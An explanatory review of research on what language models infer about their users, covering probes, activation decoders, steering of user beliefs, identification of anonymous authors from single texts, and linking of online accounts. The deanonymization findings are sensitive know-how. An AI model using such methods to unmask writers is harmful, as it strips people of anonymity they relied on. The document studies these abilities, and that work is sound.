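| Attribute | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Floor, GPT-3.5 to Llama |
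|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

All four reading probes fall within the margin of error of the floor, and all four control probes fall below it. Counting words in only the user's messages worked as well as counting words in the whole conversation, so the cues are in what the made-up user writes. The lower scores in the last column show that the classifier had also picked up habits of the model that wrote the text, which carry no information about the user.

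Garg also proposes a normalised score, which measures how much of the distance between the floor and the best possible result the probe covers:

score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The *ceiling* is the best accuracy anyone could reach from the full conversation, and the ceiling minus the floor is the *headroom*. Nobody knows the ceiling for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender, the headroom is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, and the reading probe scores (0.94 − 0.92) / 0.08 = 0.25. Garg reports 0.27 because the floor before rounding is closer to 0.918. The control probe is less accurate than the floor, so its score is −0.09.

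Neither number is strong evidence, because small changes in the floor or ceiling change the score a lot. The reading probe would score 0.45 if the true floor were 0.89, the lower end of its interval, and zero if it were 0.94, the upper end. The ceiling may also be too high, since some role-played users probably give no usable sign of their gender. Lowering it to 0.96 would double the score to about 0.5. Garg recommends comparing the raw accuracies here because the gap between floor and ceiling is so small.

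Garg also tested published probes that separate true statements from false ones, and these did better than a word-counting classifier. Both were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then used to judge Spanish–English translations. The classifier scored 0.49, no better than chance, while the probes scored 0.97. The wording learned from the number statements did not help with translations, so the probes must have found something more general in the activations.

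Llama 2 Chat may have a user model despite Garg's result. If the text makes the attribute obvious, a word counter and a probe will both do well, whether the model has inferred the attribute or only carried the words forward through its layers. Garg acknowledges this and writes that a proper test would need data in which the wording doesn't give the attribute away.

Taken literally, that test would leave the model with nothing to infer from. A better version would use cues that a model can interpret from its general knowledge but that a word counter couldn't have learned from the training conversations. The clash experiment and related experiments nearly do this. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on greetings, and a word counter trained on "Hello, I'm an Asian man" would have learned nothing about miso soup. Asian-coded topics made the probe on Gemma predict "Asian" far more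 often, so the link between the food and the group must have come from Gemma.

But the probe may be detecting the topic rather than the user's ethnicity, since a conversation full of Asian dishes could make everything Asian more prominent in the activations. One could test this by having the user ask about the same dishes for a Japanese neighbour. If the probe still labelled the user "Asian", it would be detecting the topic. Holmov and colleagues also found that probes of this kind do badly on natural conversations.

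The 89.5% accuracy on Reddit comments is also better evidence than the results on role-played conversations, because the comments came from real people in a different setting. A word counter trained on made-up chats would probably do worse than the probe on Reddit, since Garg's floor for gender fell to 0.76 when only the model that wrote the conversations changed. Nobody seems to have tested this. The accuracy also depends on what share of the commenters were men.

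### What the steering results still show

The floor applies only to what a probe can read, not to what happens when researchers edit the activations. Garg describes the method as a complement to such editing tests, which show whether the model uses the information. Steering Llama 2 Chat changed its answers to the same question in the expected direction, which a word counter can't explain. The prices that rose with socioeconomic status show the same for a later group of models.

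It is less certain what the direction represents. The Harvard probes learned from conversations in which richer and poorer users presumably talked about different things, so the "low status" direction could represent either that the user has little money or that the conversation is about saving money. Either would change advice about flights. The edit had the same effect as the user saying "I have a low income", which favours the first interpretation because that statement is clearly about the user. However, the statement also makes money a topic of the conversation.

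It is also unclear how much of this happens without steering. An edit shows how the model responds when its activations move in a certain direction by a distance the researcher chooses, and ordinary cues may move them much less. Chen and colleagues address this by measuring how cues affect the user representation and how the representation affects the answer. But these measurements show that cues change the answer through the representation only if the cues move the same part of the activations that the edits move. To check, researchers could give the model a cue, hold its user representation where it would have been without the cue, and see whether the answer still changes.

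If it did, the cue would be affecting the answer by another route, as cues for race seem to have done in Tonneau and colleagues' experiments on advice. Steering towards "no information" failed in Neplenbroek and colleagues' models, perhaps for the same reason, or perhaps only because the probe's category was a poor one. The steering results therefore support the claim that some open chat models contain directions in their activations that roughly correspond to user attributes and can change the answers. They don't show how much of the difference between the answers two users receive is due to those directions.

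Steering also can't show whether a model has a view of a particular person, because a probe finds only the categories that researchers label. The Harvard probes sort users into four age groups, two genders, three education levels and three income levels, which gives 72 kinds of user. Knowing a user's kind provides at most 6.2 of the about 33 bits needed to identify one person among everyone alive, and the probes couldn't distinguish two evaluators of the same kind.

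## Extracting and editing what a model believes about its user

The Harvard probes learned to predict attributes that the researchers had assigned to made-up users. Those labels are a poor guide to why a model answers as it does. When Gemma treats a man as a woman because he talked about clothing design, its belief that he is a woman affects its answers, but the probe is trained to output "man". Some researchers have therefore started to train on the model's belief about the user, whether true or false.

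Viegas (2024), one of the researchers behind the Harvard dashboard, asked in a talk whether a probe that outputs "wealthy" after the sentence "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" has found an attribute of the user or only of the words. Garg's word-counting classifier raises the same doubt. Looking for a belief is one way to approach the question, because a belief should have consequences that a word alone doesn't. For example, a model that takes its user to be wealthy should also suggest expensive hotels later in the conversation.

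### Follow-up questions

The study by Choi and colleagues, from the research group Transluce, turns this idea into a measurement. The researchers continue a conversation with a question whose answer depends on the attribute. For nationality, they might ask where to renew a driver's license, and a reply that names an office in Tokyo assumes that the user lives in Japan. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, then reads the exchange and answers a multiple-choice question about which value of the attribute the reply assumed, if any. The researchers repeat this for several replies and shuffle the options each time. The average is the model's revealed belief:

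*p*(value) = average probability, over replies and shuffles, that the reply assumed this value

If the judge is 90% sure that one reply assumed Japan and 50% sure about a vaguer one, *p*(Japan) is 0.7.

Models also make assumptions when they know nothing about the user. Llama 3.1 tends to assume users are American, so a reply that assumes an American user is weak evidence that the model picked this up from the conversation. The researchers therefore asked each question again with no information about the user. They kept an example only if the correct value had the highest probability and this probability was more than 0.01 higher than without the information. This threshold is low, because they generated only two replies per prompt and two replies can easily differ by more than 0.01 by chance.

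They used this filter to build a large set of training data covering 80 categories of attribute, from gender to how often someone exercises, with 3 to 20 possible values each. Each example has a system prompt that reveals the attribute and a question for which it matters. For example, the system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. About 79,000 of 399,000 examples, or one in five, passed the filter for the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and about one in four passed for the 70-billion version. Some of the rejected examples were probably badly written. In others, the information was in the prompt but the reply didn't visibly depend on it, so putting a fact about the user in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will act on it.

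Revealing the model's beliefs was much harder in real conversations. The researchers used PRISM, a set of conversations with people of known background that Kearney and colleagues also used, and found that many follow-up questions push the model towards one answer whoever the user is. For example, the third-person story almost always had a female character. Asking for a Wikipedia-style biography box about the user and an obituary worked better, and the researchers kept a conversation only if both requests revealed the same gender. They found no suitable requests for any other attribute, or for the larger Llama. On real conversations, the comparison with revealed beliefs therefore covers only gender in one small model, and leaves out users about whom the model's answers were inconsistent.

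### A decoder for activations

Choi and colleagues then trained a *decoder*, a language model that takes another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It starts as a copy of the model under study, on the theory that a model is well placed to interpret its own activations. The researchers feed it a string of question marks, replace the activations at those positions with ones recorded from the original model, and add a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They train the decoder to give answers that match the revealed beliefs.

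The decoder gets only the activations from the user's question, since the system prompt would often contain the answer. Those activations can still carry the information.

Probes need a separate classifier for every attribute, while a decoder can try to answer questions about attributes it never saw in training. To test this, the researchers trained a decoder on 74 categories and held back six others (gender, age group, religion, region, employment and marital status). On most of their datasets, the decoder did about as well as asking Llama directly in free form, or better. It did worse only on a set of invented self-descriptions, where it had to name the user's country, occupation or religion from more than 60 options each.

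On the PRISM conversations, the decoder identified users' actual gender correctly in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for asking the model, and matched the model's revealed belief in 73%. A decoder that only picked up gendered writing should predict actual gender at least as well as the model's belief, so the gap suggests that it detects something closer to what the model goes on to assume. The decoder also predicted this belief better than a probe trained on users' actual gender, but the comparison is uneven. The probe had been trained on PRISM conversations and the decoder had not, but the probe received activations from only five tokens in one layer, far fewer than the decoder.

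An accuracy of 61% is low for a two-way distinction, even if the model itself can't tell much from these conversations. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the decoder got 47% of the users right, and always naming the more common gender would probably have done as well. Asking that model directly gave the right answer for 26% of users in free form and 6% in multiple choice. Random guessing among male, female and non-binary would get about a third right, so the 6% probably reflects how the model was trained to treat questions about a person's gender rather than what it could infer. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking models directly may become less reliable as the models become more capable. Their evidence is two sizes of one model from 2024, but GPT-5's refusal to guess in Panda and colleagues' test fits the pattern.

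### Changing what the decoder reads

To test whether Llama uses what the decoder reads, the researchers changed the activations in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to give a different answer, such as "male" instead of "female". They then put the changed activations back into Llama and checked whether its behaviour changed.

The result depended on which layers the decoder read. With a version that read only a middle layer, the decoder's answers switched to the new value, but Llama's changed much less. With a version that read every layer, both sets of answers changed, though they matched more closely for gender than for country. Neither version was clearly better when used only for reading. A display of the first decoder's readings could therefore look accurate to users and still be a poor tool for correcting the model.

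The training data made a similar difference. A decoder trained on an older, more general set of questions about activations did nearly perfectly on the invented self-descriptions and about as well as the new decoder on PRISM, but it was much worse than the new decoder at changing Llama's behaviour. Good reading scores are therefore weak evidence that a decoder relies on the part of the activations that drives Llama's answers.

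In a further test, the researchers changed activations without using the decoder. They looked for individual neurons, single units inside a layer, that strongly affected which country Llama assigned to a user, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then raised the activity of the French neurons, for example, while Llama read a message from someone who can't start the day without kimchi stew, and asked Llama to write a biography box. The more they raised it, the more likely Llama was to write "France". The decoder's answer changed roughly in step, although it had not been trained on such edits. Even the decoder that read only one layer did well here. This is probably the best evidence that the decoder reads something Llama uses, because the researchers had picked the neurons for their effect on Llama's output, not on the decoder.

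The same group has since moved away from predefined attributes. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train decoders directly to predict a model's behaviour from its activations.

### Compressing the belief into 128 numbers

Belief Self-Distillation, a method from Holmov and colleagues, takes the opposite approach, starting from a fixed list of questions about the user and looking for the smallest piece of the activations that lets a model answer them. It needs no data about who the users really are, because the model supplies the labels.

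The researchers run two copies of the same model and leave the weights of both unchanged. One copy, the *teacher*, reads a conversation. At the last token, the researchers take the activations *h* from one layer, which are 4,096 numbers, and multiply them by a matrix *A*, the *read map*. The result is a *user vector* of only 128 numbers:

*v* = *A* × *h*

The other copy, the *student*, never sees the conversation. It gets only a multiple-choice question, such as what the user's income level is. A second matrix *B*, the *write map*, turns the 128 numbers back into 4,096, and the researchers add these to the student's activations:

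new *h* = *h* + *B* × *v*

The student can know about this user only what comes through *v*. Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the student answers the questions as the model does when it has read the conversation. For each question, the loss compares the two sets of probabilities:

loss = sum over options of *b* × ln(*b* / *b̂*)

Here *b* is the probability the model assigns to an option after reading the conversation, and *b̂* is the student's probability for that option. Suppose the model gives "male" 80% and "female" 20%. If the student gives each 50%, the loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the student gives 75% and 25%, the loss is about 0.007. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the model's.

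The researchers trained the maps on about 50,000 texts, a mix of real conversations with chatbots and prompts written to get models to misbehave. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. The user vectors kept nearly all of the information that simple probes could find in the full activations. Probes trained on the 4,096 numbers predicted Llama's answers with an F1 score of 0.70, and probes trained on the 128 numbers scored 0.67. (This version of F1 counts rare answers as much as common ones.)

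To change a belief, the researchers average the user vectors from conversations in which the model guessed "male", do the same for "female", and add the difference between the two averages to the model's activations through *B*. Ordinary steering computes the difference from the full activations and adds it directly, without the maps. The table shows the percentage of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user that changed with each method at its most effective strength.

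| Model | Through the user vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51 | 38 | 27 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44 | 21 | 15 |

Llama's result is more impressive than OLMo's or Qwen3's. A random vector changed more than a quarter of Qwen3's answers, so its beliefs seem easy to disturb by any means. Much of the effect comes from the write map, *B*. With everything else kept the same, the trained map did better than a random matrix on 85 of 86 changes for Llama, 71 for OLMo and 62 for Qwen3.

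The edits were also imprecise. Steering one attribute in Llama changed 37% of its answers about the other twelve on average, so an edit to the user's income would typically change four or five other beliefs. Some of these changes could be reasonable, since learning that a user is poor should also lower the estimated odds that they went to university. Nobody has separated such revisions from damage, and 37% is well above the 13% that a random vector achieved on the attribute used for comparison.

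A model's beliefs about its user also affect what it refuses. Ghandeharioun and colleagues reported this effect in 2024, and Holmov and colleagues found in 2026 that it occurred even when the request stayed the same.

### Does a multiple-choice answer count as a belief?

Holmov and colleagues call the model's multiple-choice answers beliefs, but the answers are closer to elicited guesses, because the researchers ask the model directly about its user. The same method gave 6% on gender in the larger Llama. The two kinds of measurement can give different results, as they did in Neplenbroek and colleagues' miso soup conversations.

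The multiple-choice answers also depend on the wording. The researchers asked about each attribute in at least four ways and rotated the options. On average, 72% to 78% of the versions gave the same answer as the majority, so the "belief" changed with the phrasing or the order of the options about a quarter of the time. Refusals are a lesser problem than wording for small models, which failed to give a usable answer in under 5% of cases on average, with a maximum of 14.4% for Llama on political orientation.

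A more serious issue is that the flip rates use the same kind of question as the training. The maps were trained on tens of thousands of examples of how to influence these answers, while ordinary steering used none, so a jump from 21% to 78% shows that the training worked, as expected. The more interesting question is whether the edited belief spreads to other answers, but the evidence for this is a handful of examples. In one, an edit changed the main character of a story, and in another, it changed which film the model recommended. Follow-up questions like those in the Transluce study could measure how often this happens.

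The researchers show that probes generalize better when trained on natural conversations. Probes trained on explicit statements, such as "Hi! I don't have much money" before an unrelated task, fell from near-perfect scores to 0.43 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen3 and 0.40 for OLMo 3 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred to explicit statements with little loss. Llama's scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on explicit statements.

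Holmov and colleagues conclude that explicit cues may produce a different representation from the one that forms in ordinary conversation. That would weaken many of the probing studies, but the explicit prompts also differ from natural conversations in other ways, which might explain the result.

 

The statements come in a fixed template, so a probe can learn the template's wording. The labels also differ, because the target is the stated fact in one case and the model's own guess in the other. Each value was equally common in the artificial prompts, while the natural guesses were lopsided. Llama guessed "university" as the education level of 94% of users, and a probe trained on an even split would make many mistakes there even if it read the model correctly. The drop is still a good reason to distrust probes tested only on explicit statements.

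### A signal that grows with the change in recommendations

Neither method measures how strongly ordinary cues change a model's activations. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measure this without any labels for the user in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote matched pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair included cues associated with a group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and the other had neutral remarks in the same places. Both ended with a request for five films. The study used 50 pairs for each of nine groups, defined by race, gender or age, and five models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

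For each pair, they subtracted the neutral activations from the cued ones at the last token of the request, and measured how large the difference was:

signal = length of (cued − neutral) / length of the activations for the request alone

Suppose each token has only two activation values. If the cued activations are (5, 6) and the neutral activations are (2, 2), they differ by (3, 4), which has length 5. If the activations for the request alone have length 10, the signal is 5/10 = 0.5.

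They compared this signal with how much the recommended films changed, measured by how different the plot summaries were and how many more of the films GPT-4o classed as typical of the group. Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations of all five models. Cues associated with white people changed none of them, which fits Kantharuban and colleagues' finding that the default answer is already close to the one for white users.

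Where the films changed, the signal was usually larger for pairs whose films changed more. The highest correlation was 0.87, for Llama 3 and Asian-coded cues, so the signal accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between pairs. For Black-coded cues, correlations with the change in plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the models. Correlations were weak for many age groups, and at most 0.34 for white-coded cues, where there was little change to predict.

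Some correlation was to be expected, because Yan and colleagues took the signal from layers they had already identified as carrying the cue's effect to the output. Any remark that has a larger effect on those layers will tend to change the answer more, whatever its topic. The researchers say they can't separate a demographic inference from the topic of the cue, and they don't claim that the models work out a user's identity before answering.

 

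When a conversation contained cues for two attributes, such as race and gender, the combined difference in activations was roughly a weighted sum of the two separate differences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the sum scored 0.65 on average when the separate differences came from the same scenario, and a single difference scored 0.44. The score fell to about 0.1 when the researchers used differences from another scenario with cues for the same groups. Most of each difference therefore seems to depend on the particular words and topics, because the differences should have been largely interchangeable if the activations mainly recorded "this user is Asian".

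The changes in recommendations did not add up in the same way. With two kinds of cue together, the recommended films changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes from each cue alone.

### Removing one attribute

The researchers also tried to remove a cue's influence. They averaged the differences for one attribute over many conversations, which leaves the part that the conversations share, and scaled the result to a length of 1 to get a direction *d*. While the model wrote its answer, they subtracted that direction from the activations:

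new *h* = *h* − α × (*d* · *h*) × *d*

The product *d* · *h* measures how far the activations point along *d*. If it is 2, an α of 1 brings it to 0. An α of 5, the highest value tried, brings it to 2 − 5 × 2 = −8, well past zero. Several of the strongest effects come from α = 5, so they are better evidence that the edit can control the answers than that it cleanly removes *d* from the activations.

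On Qwen3 8B at that strength, the edit moved the recommendations up to 9.2 times as far as an instruction to ignore demographics did. On Mistral, the instruction sometimes moved recommendations towards the stereotype. The edits lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by at most 2.8 points.

Removing one attribute while leaving another alone was harder. Yan and colleagues tested 18 settings, each a combination of a model, a pair of attributes and the attribute to remove. The share of films typical of the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven settings, but the other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those. The best result was on Mistral, where removing gender lowered the share of gender-typed films by 17 percentage points and barely changed the share of race-typed films. On Qwen3, the shares of race-typed and age-typed films fell together.

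Successfully removing a model's belief about its user isn't always an improvement. The researchers point out that a child who asks for films should probably get films for children, and an edit that removes age would also remove that adjustment.

### Tracing the answer back to neurons

*Circuit tracing* starts from a word that a model has written and works backwards to the neurons that contributed to it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to beliefs about users in a short case study on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. An invented user says he lifts heavy weights at the gym and asks for a biography box, and the model fills in the gender field with "Male". The researchers then looked for neurons that contributed more to the answer for one gender than for the others.

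Some neurons separated male users from the rest almost perfectly. One neuron in layer 24 accounted for about 5% of the output score for male users and 1% for the rest, and contributed more in every male example than in any of the others. Its description, which another model had generated earlier, mentions gender markers. These results show that the answer depends on a few identifiable neurons, but a neuron that late in the network may only help the model write the word "Male". The method starts from a word the model writes, so it can't find a belief that the model never puts into words.

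Arora and colleagues call their data "relatively contrived." They also report that the model does not keep its inferences at a fixed token, which is a problem for methods that read one position. Belief Self-Distillation and the signal from Yan and colleagues both use only the last token before the reply, which may hold only the information the model needs for that reply. The Transluce decoder reads the user's whole message, so it is less affected.

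### Categories and single reviewers

All of these experiments used open models with at most 70 billion weights, and most of the models had 14 billion or fewer. None tested whether the results hold for the much larger commercial models of 2026, and outsiders can't check because they have no access to those models' activations. A larger model could form more detailed beliefs about its users, or the kind of training that taught the larger Llama to avoid questions about gender could make its beliefs harder to elicit.

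The beliefs are broad. A user vector has 128 numbers, enough to describe a person in great detail, but training kept only what helped to answer the 13 questions. Holmov and colleagues also found that only about 20% of each vector differs between users.

That varying part was similar across the three models. After the researchers aligned the models' vectors by a rotation, one model adopted another's belief about a user in 53% to 54% of the conversations where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation. The models may have learned a similar picture of people from similar text, but answering the same 13 questions about the same conversations would also make their vectors more alike.

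Some of the 13 attributes are relevant to evaluators, such as whether the user trusts AI and whether they tolerate errors. But the directions for "trusting", "tolerant of errors" and "conversational rather than hostile" were nearly the same in the activations. The models seem to have one rough scale from difficult to easy-going users, on which a careful reviewer who distrusts AI would look much like a rude one. This may be partly because more than half of the training data consisted of prompts written to make models misbehave, so the scale may mostly separate those prompts from ordinary conversations.

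The revealed-belief method could be extended to a single reviewer, since Choi and colleagues count knowledge of a particular fact as a user attribute. A researcher could give a model past reviews by Anna, the hypothetical reviewer who finds every arithmetic error and never opens a cited source, and ask which parts of a new report someone else should check before she approves it. If the model answered "the citations", it would be assuming something about Anna that her age, job and employer don't reveal. The researcher would have to repeat the test with reviews by Ben, who checks sources and skips the arithmetic, because a model that gave the same answer for both would only be relying on its assumptions about reviewers in general.

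## Recognising one author and predicting one person's answers

A model could go beyond inferring what kind of person someone is by naming the author of a text, or by predicting an individual's answers more accurately than knowledge of people in general allows. It could have one of these abilities without the other.

The best-known early report of author recognition concerns Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has published a great deal online. A researcher known as Janus gave a 300-word comment by Gwern to GPT-4's base model, the version trained to predict text but not yet to chat. The model named Gwern as the author with 92% confidence. This ability is nicknamed *truesight*.

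The report shows that recognition is possible but not how common it is. The 92% is the model's confidence about one comment, not a success rate, and the model had probably read far more by Gwern than by almost anyone else. The LessWrong forum essay *Truesight* criticised most of the evidence as still anecdotal and proposed a benchmark.

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her from unpublished drafts, including writing from high school and in genres she had never published in. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished* (2026), 125 words of a political column were enough, even though she had logged out and left out saved preferences. Other people got weaker results. In a discussion titled *Claude doesn't know who you are*,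 also on LessWrong, one commenter reported a step back from Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples. Another thought such results depended on quirks of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### One text and no list of candidates

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 18,677 texts. They gave the models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples, so they could use only the text and what they had learned in training. The researchers mostly avoided chat apps and coding tools because, in an early run, Claude Code had quoted the account holder's e-mail address when naming that person as the author.

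The largest set was 15,136 peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. One of the researchers, who had co-chaired the conference programme, ran this part alone. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model, for 5%. There were 3,342 reviewers, so a random pick from a complete list would have been right about 0.03% of the time.

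People who write under a username were harder to identify. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments and Opus 5.5 for 17%. The results varied a lot by forum, with Fable 5.2 identifying the writer of 79% of the comments in a C++ programming forum but only 13% in an anthropology forum.

The models gave a confidence with each answer, and for some models it helped predict whether the answer was right. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Someone who acted only on these answers would identify about 22% of the authors (0.25 × 0.87) and be wrong about one time in eight. DeepSeek reported the highest average confidence of the five models but identified the fewest authors, so a confidence like the 92% for Gwern means little without a record of how often the model is right.

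Some of the successes come from knowing who works on what. For each of 34 recent papers on language processing, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the main text and asked to name the author, it was right for 76%. The subject alone was enough for about half of these papers, although the sample is small.

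Style matters more in other kinds of text than in papers. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. On 398 reviews that six people had donated from their own files, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%.

One of Fable 5.2's explanations shows how guesses about attributes could lead to a name. The text was a review for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, and the clues listed were the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of whether economic growth makes people happier, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. The first two leave only a few specialists, and the language rules out most of those. The explanation may not match how the model reached the name, but a model could only get from these clues to a name if it already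 had information about who the specialists were.

### How much depends on the training data

Fable 5.2 named the writer of 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year. The figure was 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts and 2% for users with none. The model also recognised every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of the stories by authors without a profile there.

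Outsiders can't search the models' training data, so Desai and colleagues gave each model only a person's name and asked it to rate how well it knew them, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews written by people it rated 3, and for none of those written by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor than posting activity of which accounts it could identify.

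These ratings come from the same model that names the authors, so they don't measure exposure directly. A more direct measure is how often a reviewer's name appears near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text. This measure correlated at only 0.31 with how often Fable 5.2 recognised the reviewer, perhaps because Anthropic's training data differs from that collection.

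A smaller experiment shows how a model could pick up an author's habits just by learning to predict the next word. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small, older model, from scratch on the works of a single author. It then predicted unseen text by that author more accurately than text by others. To name the author, a model must also have seen the name together with the text.

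Longer reasoning helps a model recognise authors who are only slightly familiar to it. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest, though there were only 19 such accounts. Its accuracy stayed at about 90% on very familiar accounts. On unfamiliar accounts, it was zero at every setting except the highest, where it was 8%.

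Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each one. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts that it rated as familiar and had recognised from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor had recognised. This suggests that the model has stored something about how particular people write, although a human reader might not find the imitations convincing.

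### Linking two accounts of the same person

A model with no prior knowledge of someone can still identify them if it has other text by them to compare. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* on people whose accounts they could link with certainty. They report *precision*, the share of the system's answers that are right, and *recall*, the share of people it correctly matches. The system may give no answer for some people, which usually raises precision and lowers recall.

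In one test, the researchers looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links from the accounts. At 99% precision, the language models found 45.1% of the owners, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. At 90% precision, the share found fell only from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000.

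Matching was harder when the text contained less information about the person. For 9,781 Reddit users, the researchers compared opinions about films in the largest film forum with opinions in smaller ones. Recall was 2.8% at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90%, and depended mostly on how many films a user had mentioned in both places. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had only one film in common between the two, and 48.1% of those who had at least ten. When the researchers split all of each user's comments into two periods a year apart, the system matched about a third of 5,000 users from a pool of 10,000 at 99% precision.

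These figures are probably higher than they would be for people who try to stay anonymous. The LinkedIn owners had linked their accounts publicly, so they may have shared more about themselves than others do. Everyone in these tests also had a match in the pool. In practice many people will not, and this lowers precision:

precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of people searched for who have an account in the pool. Of those with an account, the system matches a share *T* to the correct account and a share *W* to the wrong one. *F* is the share of people without an account whom it matches to somebody. Suppose that *T* is 45% and that *W* and *F* are both 0.45%. If everyone searched for has an account in the pool, precision is 99%. If only one person in a hundred does, it is 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.000045 + 0.004455), or 50%.

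Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall on the two-period Reddit data would still be about 9% at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on the test having produced no false matches among about 5,000 people without a match. A single false match would have made *F* 0.02% and kept precision below one third. If the true value of *F* were 0.02%, the test would still have had more than a one-in-three chance of finding no false matches, but precision would be about 4%.

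It is also unclear how much this kind of matching depends on the training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that Reddit and Hacker News are in most training data and that LinkedIn is not. The models receive both texts, so they can match them without having memorised anything about the author. More reasoning improved the results, which Lermen and colleagues take as some evidence that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. Desai and colleagues' results weaken that argument, because more reasoning also helped their models to recall people about whom they had memorised little.

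One of their tests used partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, in which an AI interviewed 125 scientists about their work. The researchers judged that an agent with web access correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and got two wrong. Recognition in this test depended on published work that the agent could look up.

### Predicting what one person will answer

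To test prediction, researchers give a model some information about a person, have it predict that person's answers to other questions, and count how many it gets right. The score means little without two controls. A *group-average control* measures how many answers one could get right by treating the person as a typical member of the group, for example by always choosing the group's most common answer. A *shuffled-person control* gives the model someone else's profile but still scores its predictions against the original person's answers.

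Suppose a model reads a woman's profile, predicts her answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Guessing the most common answer in her group each time would get 66 right, so the 70% score overstates how well the model understands her. The model gained only four correct answers, equal to 12% of the 34 questions on which she differs from her group.

Even those four are uncertain. Say the model and the group's commonest answer agree on 80 questions and are right on 58 of them. On the other 20, exactly one of the two must be right, and the model is right on 12 and the commonest answer on 8:

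model = 58 + 12 = 70

commonest answer = 58 + 8 = 66

Someone tossing a coin on those 20 questions would get 12 or more right about a quarter of the time, so a researcher would need many questions or many people to show that the gain was real. If the researcher replaces her profile with a stranger's and the model still gets 68 right, only two of the 70 correct answers depend on the profile being hers. The rest of the gain might come from having any profile at all, which could lead the model to answer more like a person and less like an assistant.

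*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this kind. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, and a language model given each transcript then answered survey questions as that person would. The model matched about 69% of the person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 85% is 69% divided by 81%.

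As a rough group-average control, the study also tested agents that knew only a person's demographics. These scored 71% on the same adjusted scale, so the interview added about 14 points, or roughly 11 points of raw accuracy. The gain is large, but some of it may come from people having told the interviewer things the survey later asked about.

Later work on *digital twins*, models set up to answer as a particular person, had weaker results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, ran 19 studies with people and their twins. The twins were 75% accurate, but personas based only on demographics did as well. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's own was about 0.2, which means the twins explained about 4% of the differences between people. Detailed personal information raised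 the correlation, so the twins did capture something about the individual. Accuracy didn't reflect this because it is high whenever most people answer alike, while correlation measures whether the model can tell who answers differently.

### A test with both controls

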